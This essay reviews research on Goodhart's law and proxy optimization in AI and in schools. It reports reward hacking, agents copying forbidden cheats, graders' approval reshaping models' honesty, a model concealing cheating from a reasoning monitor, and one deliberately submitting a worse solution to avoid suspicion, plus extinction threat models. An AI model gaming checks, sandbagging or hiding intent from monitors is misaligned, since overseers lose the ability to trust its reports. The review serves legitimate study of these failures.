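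Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued that agents' values influence which plans they consider, and denied that agents choose plans by maximizing their own concepts. Someone who wants a good relationship, for example, does not look for the one that would most strongly activate their concept of a good relationship. In another of his examples, an otherwise kind man becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular vacation home. If he knows this about himself, he will avoid the house and try to change, so his values don't have to work well in every situation. Turner saw the danger in designs that search all possible plans for the one a grader scores highest.

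If Turner is right, whether imperfect values are fatal depends on how a system makes decisions. A company that generates thousands of plans and carries out the one its scoring model ranks first is using a small version of the design Turner warns against. The damage then depends on how many plans the company chooses from and how often bad plans get very high scores.

### When selecting harder stops helping

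*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this kind of selection statistically. It considers a large set of options, such as research papers or strategic plans, each with a true value *U*, an error *X*, and a proxy score *P* = *U* + *X*. Optimizing means keeping only the options that score above some threshold, and optimizing harder means raising the threshold. The result depends largely on the *tails* of the distributions of *U* and *X*, meaning how quickly very high values become rare.

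*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*. Otherwise, the tail is light, or thin. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a very thin tail. A value more than eight standard deviations above the mean is about 50 billion times rarer than one more than four above it. In one heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding *x* is proportional to 1/*x*³, so doubling *x* makes exceeding it only eight times rarer, however large *x* is.

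Height has a light tail, and wealth has a heavy one. If two strangers have a combined height of 13 feet, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined wealth of $2 billion, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Similarly, when the error has a heavy tail and true value does not, an extremely high proxy score is probably almost all error.

Suppose first that *U* and *X* are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Because their distributions are identical, each accounts on average for half of the score *U* + *X*, so an option that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. The average true value is 0.56 among the top half of the options, 1.9 among the top 1%, and 3.5 among the top millionth. Half of the apparent gain is illusory, but stricter selection always increases the expected true value, which can grow without limit.

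Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this result to errors that are correlated with true value. Let *a* be the variance of *U*, *b* the variance of *X*, and *c* their covariance. If *a* is greater than *b*, the average true value above a high threshold *m* is approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

In the equal-variance example, this fraction is one half. Its numerator, *a* + *c*, is the covariance between true value and the proxy. With normal distributions, therefore, a proxy positively correlated with true value among ordinary options remains useful however hard anyone optimizes for it. If civilization's proxies were like this, their past success would be a fair guide to how well they would work under stronger optimization.

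Heavy-tailed errors can make extreme selection no better than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options eventually returns to the average of all the options as selection gets stronger. The proof uses a slightly stricter definition of a heavy tail.

Suppose true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two errors that both average 0.15. One has an exponential tail. The other never falls below 0.1, and its chance of exceeding any larger *x* is (0.1/*x*)³.

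| Options kept | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best 10% by the proxy | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Best 1 in 560 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Best 1 in 2,700 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Best 1 in 89,000 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The exponential column stops changing because the odds between good and bad options stay the same as the threshold rises. With the heavy-tailed error, the odds approach even. To reach a score of 5, a worthless option needs an error of 5 and a perfect one needs an error of 4, so the worthless option is about half as likely to succeed. At a score of 50, they need errors of 50 and 49, and the worthless option is 94% as likely to succeed, so merit has little effect on which options reach the threshold.

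Among the best 10%, the heavy-tailed proxy does better than the other one, and its correlation with true value across all the options is 0.96. Anyone who had tried only moderate selection would have good reason to prefer it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how far to trust such a proxy. If its correlation with true value is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough and rather cautious. In the example above, it would set the limit at the top 30%, though true value keeps rising until about the top 8%.

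They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead classify cases by where true value ends up. In the *benign* form, the correlation between proxy and true value fades among the top options, but true value still rises to its maximum, as in the example with normal distributions. In the weak form, true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The heavy-tailed column is therefore strong by the older definition, since selection beyond a certain point does harm, but weak by the newer one, since true value falls no further than the average.

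How bad an average result would be depends on the options. A city that chose at random among policies its council had seriously considered would probably remain an ordinary city, but a vastly powerful system that chose at random among everything it could do to the planet might kill everyone.

True value can also end up below the average if worse options tend to have larger errors. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value cannot fall below zero, and the options closest to zero are the most likely to have huge errors. Above a high threshold *m*, the average true value is about (η/*m*)^(*b*−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger *b* now means a thinner tail. If η = 1 and *m* = 10, that is about 0.01 when *b* = 3 and 0.001 when *b* = 4, so here the thinner tail leads to lower true value.

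Thin tails are thus not enough to make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed. The proxy's error is also normally distributed for options within one standard deviation of the average, and is zero for all others. As the threshold rises, mediocre options with large errors come to outnumber excellent ones among those selected, and the average true value returns to zero, where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has the heaviest tails for the worst options. True value then falls without limit. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and fairly accurate would not reveal the problem.

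El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever it has already shown them. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction correlate at 0.8. The best version has a true satisfaction of 56,539. The version that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, has a true satisfaction of 986. They do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how feedback between an algorithm and its users could produce very large errors.

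In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. They want a principled limit on how far developers optimize such systems, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The mathematics supports their claim about the breaking point better than it supports their claim about the default. The conditions that drive true value to its minimum are special too, and which conditions real goals meet is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open-source reward models appeared thin-tailed, but they suspect that the errors in such models depend on the quality of the answers.

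True value can also recover after a decline. In numerical calculations with another type of error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that it rose, fell, and then rose to a new high. They have not proved this result, and they warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

### How much information a safe goal needs

In these statistical models, the proxy's error is given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent about their preferences to make its goal safe. The agent knows its environment and finds the best plan for its goal, which the designers set once, in advance. The goal is "consequentialist", meaning that it ranks outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. True value lies between −1 and 1.

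The paper measures success against the present, which it calls *contemporary value*. This is the best an agent could do on average if its plan contained no information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world roughly as it was.

A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would be much more dangerous, because it would rearrange the world to suit that goal. The paper assumes that almost all such rearrangements are worth close to zero, far less than the present. It counts a result as catastrophic if the result's expected value falls below a threshold set between that near-zero value and the value of the present. A catastrophe in this sense may be recoverable.

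The main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about people's preferences that the goal must contain to avoid catastrophe. One bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can convey. Let *v* be the safety threshold and *q* the value that an arbitrary goal would produce (strictly, its average plus half a standard deviation). Let *p* be the *attainability* of outcomes: the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. The goal must then contain at least

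(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))] bits.

The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become harder to find. The factor 1/*p* is there because the agent may be unable to reach the first safe outcome it knows about, and may need several before it finds one it can reach.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal would produce 0.001, and attainability is one in a million. The bracketed term is then about 3.98, so the goal needs at least about 4 million bits.

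That is half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. If people supplied the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would provide at most one bit, so they would have to make at least 4 million choices, which a large company could afford. But the requirement grows in proportion to 1/*p*. At an attainability of one in a trillion, it would be 4 trillion choices, or about 500 for every person alive. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a goal that meets it could still be unsafe.

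Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. Describing one complete outcome for an AI system that maintains a company's software, they say, might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the bracket measures how much information it takes to find *a* safe outcome, which may be far less than it takes to describe one completely. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to identify one, so the terabyte figure is relevant only if safe outcomes are extremely rare.

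The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good would tell us nothing about any other, even one that differed only in the position of a teacup. Human preferences don't work this way, since someone who objects to poisoned water on Monday will also object to it on Tuesday.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true value, and different cells are independent. The same bound applies, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a cell. They argue that reaching some outcome in a cell may be no easier than reaching a particular outcome. Their argument requires that actions have fully predictable effects and that either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is.

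That last condition is hard to accept if a cell is broad. Suppose one cell contained every future in which people are alive, free and reasonably well off. A capable agent could almost always reach one of those futures, so *p* would be close to 1, and the minimum would fall from 4 million bits to about 4. Whether a safe goal needs a vast amount of information therefore depends on whether good futures form a large set that designers can identify.

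The paper's other main theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", concerns weaker agents. Such an agent starts from the best plans available without any information and shifts toward those that score well on its goal, but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If some of the starting plans would in fact turn out better than others, then however few bits the designers can provide, some combination of goal and optimization power beats contemporary value. The agent weights plans exponentially, as in the million-state example, where moderate power raised true value and extreme power destroyed it.

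The theorem does not locate the best level of power or show how large the gain would be. Both theorems also assume that the goal stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do better if its designers kept correcting its goal, which is closer to how societies treat their institutions.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's law

All these models are much simpler than the world. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) doubt that any model simple enough to solve could settle whether misaligned optimization would end in extinction. They define the weak version of *Extinction-level Goodhart's law* as the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. This version is weak because it concerns only unlimited optimization, which may never be achievable. They take no position on whether the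 hypothesis is true.

They begin with the example of a rocket. Suppose someone argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model can help test that argument only if the Moon moves in the model, even if much else about it is unrealistic. Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one common argument for extinction:

| Step in the argument | What a model needs in order to test it |
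|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. | Good and harm must not be basic labels in the model. |
| An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource. | The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything. |
| Extreme disruption would kill people, who depend on their bodies and their environment. | Human extinction must be a possible outcome. |
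| Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. | The agent must have at least one way around them, such as working through other people, copying itself, breaking physical restrictions or using effects its designers did not know about. |

The railway junction fails this test. The model specifies the value of each state, and the system can set the switches but cannot take up the track or persuade a signal operator to help it. The statistical models reduce each option to two numbers. They can show that a proxy fails under certain conditions, but not whether a powerful agent in the real world would meet those conditions. Reassuring results have the same limitation. The 2ε bound is mathematically correct, but it does not show that anyone can keep ε small in situations nobody has seen.

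Each requirement in the table makes a model harder to solve. The real world meets all of them, but no team of experts could find the best strategy in it for a given goal and prove that it was the best. Experiments might require increasingly powerful AI systems, which would add to the danger if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether AI poses a risk of extinction. They leave open the possibility that researchers could divide the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model.

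## Experiments that push AI systems harder toward imperfect measures

History cannot isolate the effect of an institution's power, because its goals, its rivals and the law usually change as it becomes more powerful. For example, nobody can rerun the history of Germany's railway with the same punctuality figure but a management ten times better at raising it. With AI systems, researchers can hold a proxy fixed, vary how hard a system optimizes it, and check the results against a separate score that stands in for true value.

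### A model in place of human judges

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Finding out when optimizing that prediction starts to do harm would take many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices and serve as proxies.

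They optimized the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, they had a chatbot write *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, they repeatedly adjusted the chatbot to make answers with high proxy scores more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The gain in the gold score, *R*, fitted these curves:

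- Best-of-*n* selection: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α is the early benefit of moving away from the start, and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. The gain on the first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The gain on the second peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning moves much farther from the start for the same improvement, so distances are comparable only within one method.

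To see how gentle the decline can be, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 in best-of-*n* selection. (These values are only an illustration.)

| Answers to choose from, *n* | Distance, *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. Past the peak, the gain shrinks so slowly that a developer would have to multiply the number of answers by more than a hundred million to lose it all.

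Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and strong optimization would produce answers that are far too long. The decline also rules out the mildest of the statistical models, in which errors are independent and normally distributed, because true value never declines under that model.

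Larger proxies held up better. As the proxy grew, β shrank smoothly, which let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. This eases Maier and colleagues' worry about finding the breaking point, but only where a gold score is available to fit the curve.

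Gao and colleagues also calculated what might happen if developers regularly retrained the reward model on fresh judgments, as a society might revise its measures. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, using *k* successive reward models adds β*d* log *k* to the gain from reinforcement learning. The peak then comes *k* times later and is *k* times higher. Performance still declines once the revisions stop, and the formula can hold only up to some maximum *k*.

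Later work confirmed the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning curve fits those results too. A simple quadratic in *d* also fits, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

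### Agents with more ability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the optimizing agent's ability. They used four simulations: highway traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Each simulation had a true reward, and they tested nine flawed proxies across the four. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and in some cases by training them longer or giving them finer control or better information.

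In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward penalized long average commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

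True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. The kind of error mattered:

| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right considerations, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different considerations, such as speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement in only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

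Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the mathematical models, in which moderately wrong weights can do little damage while omissions can do a lot.

The proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated in most cases, but this gave little protection. A smooth curve like Gao and colleagues' would not have predicted the sudden drops either. Someone who had watched small traffic networks improve would have had no reason to expect a larger one to stop its cars.

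One of the five failures, in the epidemic simulation, is open to dispute. The proxy covered public health and the economy but ignored political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness could cause unrest, but a public health official might call it good policy. In Riverraid, by contrast, a proxy that rewarded survival and penalized shooting worked well, because better pilots passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

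Their finding about network size has not held everywhere. Later in 2022, Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and it exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did. They tested only two sizes. Still, a more capable system does not automatically put more pressure on its proxy, and more training may matter more than a larger network.

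### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used measures that companies and politicians already compete over. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. One training method reinforced the version most of them preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict what they would think of each version. GPT-4o then checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms, and human evaluators validated its checks.

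The results for text feedback below are win rates, the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained self. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** win rate | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
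| Statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** win rate | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage harmful behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Across both training methods, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Training depended only on the audience's choice, so the measure left out truth. The harm is probably not limited to simulated customers, since Llama's trained sales pitches beat its untrained ones in 56% of 925 human judgments.

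Rates of harm mostly stayed low, and the link between success and dishonesty was uneven. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, which became more engaging and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. Some of the paper's headline comparisons combine results from different training runs. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained by the first method and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback.

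The simulated customers saw only the two pitches and could not return a product, read reviews or sue. Defenders of the survival argument would say that markets have coped with dishonest sellers for centuries through such restraints, which the experiment removed. The experiment does show what competition does without them. The pressure came from the contest for approval, even though people often count rivals as a restraint on a company. El and Zou compared models before and after one round of training, so their results cannot show whether stronger pressure would eventually make customers worse off overall.

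### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* usually scores each attempt at a task. A system might learn to do the task, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because the two kinds of system behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

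Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished seeking reward from caring about what developers want by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model that cared only about what its developers wanted would break the promise less often when it believed the leadership preferred honesty, while a reward-seeker would break it more often.

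They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late snapshot believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early one, so it had not simply become less honest. Its honesty had come to depend on its beliefs about the grader. This is a problem for anyone who judges a system by its good behavior under supervision, because a long record of honesty in front of a grader doesn't show whether the system would stay honest without one.

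They found a similar trend in choices that have nothing to do with honesty, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots followed the grader's supposed preference more closely, but the results changed comparatively little when the documents gave two other authorities conflicting preferences. Deliberately training models to cheat had a larger effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model.

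This is the clearest recent evidence that more optimization can make a system pursue the proxy itself. However, the size of the effect varied between evaluations, and the invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early snapshot. The finding may also not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This does not overturn the o3 result, but reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce reward-seekers.

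### How training spreads traits it does not reward

A trait can spread in training without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to occur in answers that do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to model how natural selection changes a population. Let *s* be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If the trait depends only on the question and the answer, its average level changes by the covariance of ω and *s*.

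Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user, and three quarters of those are correct, compared with a quarter of the others. One training step makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely. Hint-following answers then become 1.1 times as likely on average (0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8), so their share rises from 50% to 55%, although the reward depends only on correctness. If both groups were equally accurate, the share would stay at 50%.

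Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, and they rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The covariance closely tracked the change as it happened. The model had learned to use the hint as a proxy for the right answer, even though nothing was wrong with the reward measure.

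*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough, so training diversity may be one such pressure.

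A crude example shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose that training rewards 20 answers, and each reward doubles the weight of the strategy behind the answer. If there is only one kind of task, a habit that works on that task can double 20 times. If there are ten kinds of task with two rewards each, a habit that works on only one kind can double only twice. Guessing what the grader will reward works on all ten, so it can still double up to 20 times, a factor of about a million, and could overtake the narrower habits even if it started far behind. Developers vary the training to make systems more generally useful, so the same step that improves a system's abilities could also make it a reward-seeker. This remains a prediction for large commercial models, though it fits the trend in o3.

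### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's cheating can influence another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

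Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid found that the difference came from a sentence in the instructions for teams, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when it was left out.

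After the first round, agents could read their teammates' code. Cheating occurred among 94% of agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent others from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated, because the cheats had shown them how to pass.

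Cheating also spread without any sign of approval. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

The agents' ability and the faulty test stayed the same throughout, so these experiments provide little evidence about optimization power and more about restraint. Nearly all agents obeyed the rule against cheating when working alone, but compliance broke down once the shared record made cheating seem acceptable. People behave similarly when they see others break a rule and get away with it. But every agent in these networks was a copy of the same model, with the same weaknesses, whereas a company's employees differ in what they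 are willing to do.

Honest agents limited the spread of cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 if an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. Warnings were less effective after the system had accepted the cheat. Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, but a new agent given only their notes was hardly more likely to cheat than usual.

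### Whether more capable systems cheat more

Vaid's comparison of models does not support a simple rule that cheating increases with capability. After seeing one accepted cheat, 96% of agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated, as did 86% of those running the older gpt-4.1 and 58% of those running gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so it evidently understood the problem. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the results, but warns that the ranking may depend on the setting. Hu and colleagues, whose work Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

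Developers can also use optimization to improve behavior. OpenAI reports that when it trained models to show traits such as truthfulness and fairness, the improvement carried over to areas outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. If that holds for stronger systems, alignment training could improve a system's goals as its power grows. The inverted U would then be a poor forecast, because it assumes a fixed proxy.

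Most of the cheating researchers have recorded has also been benign. Agents passed tests they should have failed, or blocked a ramp in a simulation. Some of it was easy to prevent. Among agents that had not yet seen a cheat, Vaid stopped most of the cheating by removing one sentence from the instructions. Once a cheat was on record, the same change only reduced the number of agents that copied it from 81 to 68 out of 84. Other fixes only hide the problem. Vaid describes an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and penalized signs of cheating during training. Under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's own documentation, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then submitted a deliberately worse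 solution on the grounds that a perfect score would look suspicious. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models are cheating less or that they are hiding it better.

The scores these experiments use to represent true value are also imperfect. Gao and colleagues used a reward model as their gold standard, El and Zou relied on GPT-4o to recognize disinformation, and Pan and colleagues wrote their true rewards themselves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. If the gold model shares some of the proxy's mistakes, true value could peak earlier than the gold score does, because both scores would keep rising while true value fell.

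The most important result for the counterargument is that optimizing a fixed proxy can first help and then harm, sometimes with little warning, even in systems that nobody built to demonstrate this. The inverted U is therefore more than a mathematical possibility. But the tasks are much smaller in scale than a society, and when true reward fell, the researchers lost no more than a training run. No experiment tested whether the proxies that governments and companies pursue also have a point beyond which further optimization does harm, or whether that harm would be irrecoverable.

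Gao and colleagues' chatbots also did nothing to influence the model that scored them. The researchers think the chatbots were not powerful enough to manipulate this proxy, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems that are.

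## What happened when schools, hospitals and firms raised the stakes on a measure

Governments sometimes run a rough version of these experiments on people. They attach a reward or penalty to an existing measure for some schools or hospitals and leave a similar group alone. If human institutions behave like the chatbots and traffic agents, the measure should become a worse guide to what it stands for as the stakes rise. This happened in several cases, but in others the incentive mostly worked as intended.

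### Altered answers in Chicago

Before 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. Then a new chief executive attached consequences to the scores. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its students reached the national norm in reading. If it did not improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Students in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade.

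Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who responded to higher stakes by changing students' answers. Using the answers that students in grades 3 to 8 gave to every question between 1993 and 2000, they searched for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell the next. The other was an improbable pattern of answers, such as 15 weak students all getting the same five hard questions right. The two signs rarely occur together in honest classrooms. They estimated that cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses moderate cheating. In a simulation where a teacher corrected six answers for half the class, the method caught fewer than 60% of cases.

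In spring 2002 the district let them retest more than 100 classrooms, a few weeks after the official exam and under conditions that kept teachers from cheating. The table gives the average gain since the previous spring, in the test's standard units. The typical reading gain across the district was 14.3.

| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated (reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
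| Large gains but no suspicious answers (reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and math) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Cheating rose in the classrooms that the new rules threatened. In a classroom one standard deviation below average, the two policies together raised the chance of suspected cheating on any one test by about 1.1 percentage points. The average chance across all classrooms was only 1.1%. Classrooms one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. The threat alone was enough, since the district did not carry it out at any elementary school on probation in those years. Cheating was 65% less likely in classrooms that mixed grades, presumably because the teacher would have had to doctor two different tests.

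Higher stakes therefore made test scores a less accurate measure of learning, but this doesn't show that Chicago's children learned less. Jacob and Levitt cite several earlier studies suggesting that high-stakes testing can raise achievement, and most classrooms showed no sign of cheating. They also think ordinary exam security could prevent most cheating of this kind at little cost. Other ways of gaming a test are harder to prevent. Some schools elsewhere raised the calorie content of lunches on test days, and disruptive students were especially likely to be suspended during testing.

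### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

A randomized trial in Kenya gives better evidence about learning. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools, half of them chosen at random for a prize scheme run by a Dutch charity. In 1998 and 1999, teachers at the winning schools received prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. The prizes depended on the average district exam scores of all pupils in grades 4 to 8. The formula gave a very low score to any pupil who was enrolled at the start but missed the exam, so that schools would not push weak pupils out.

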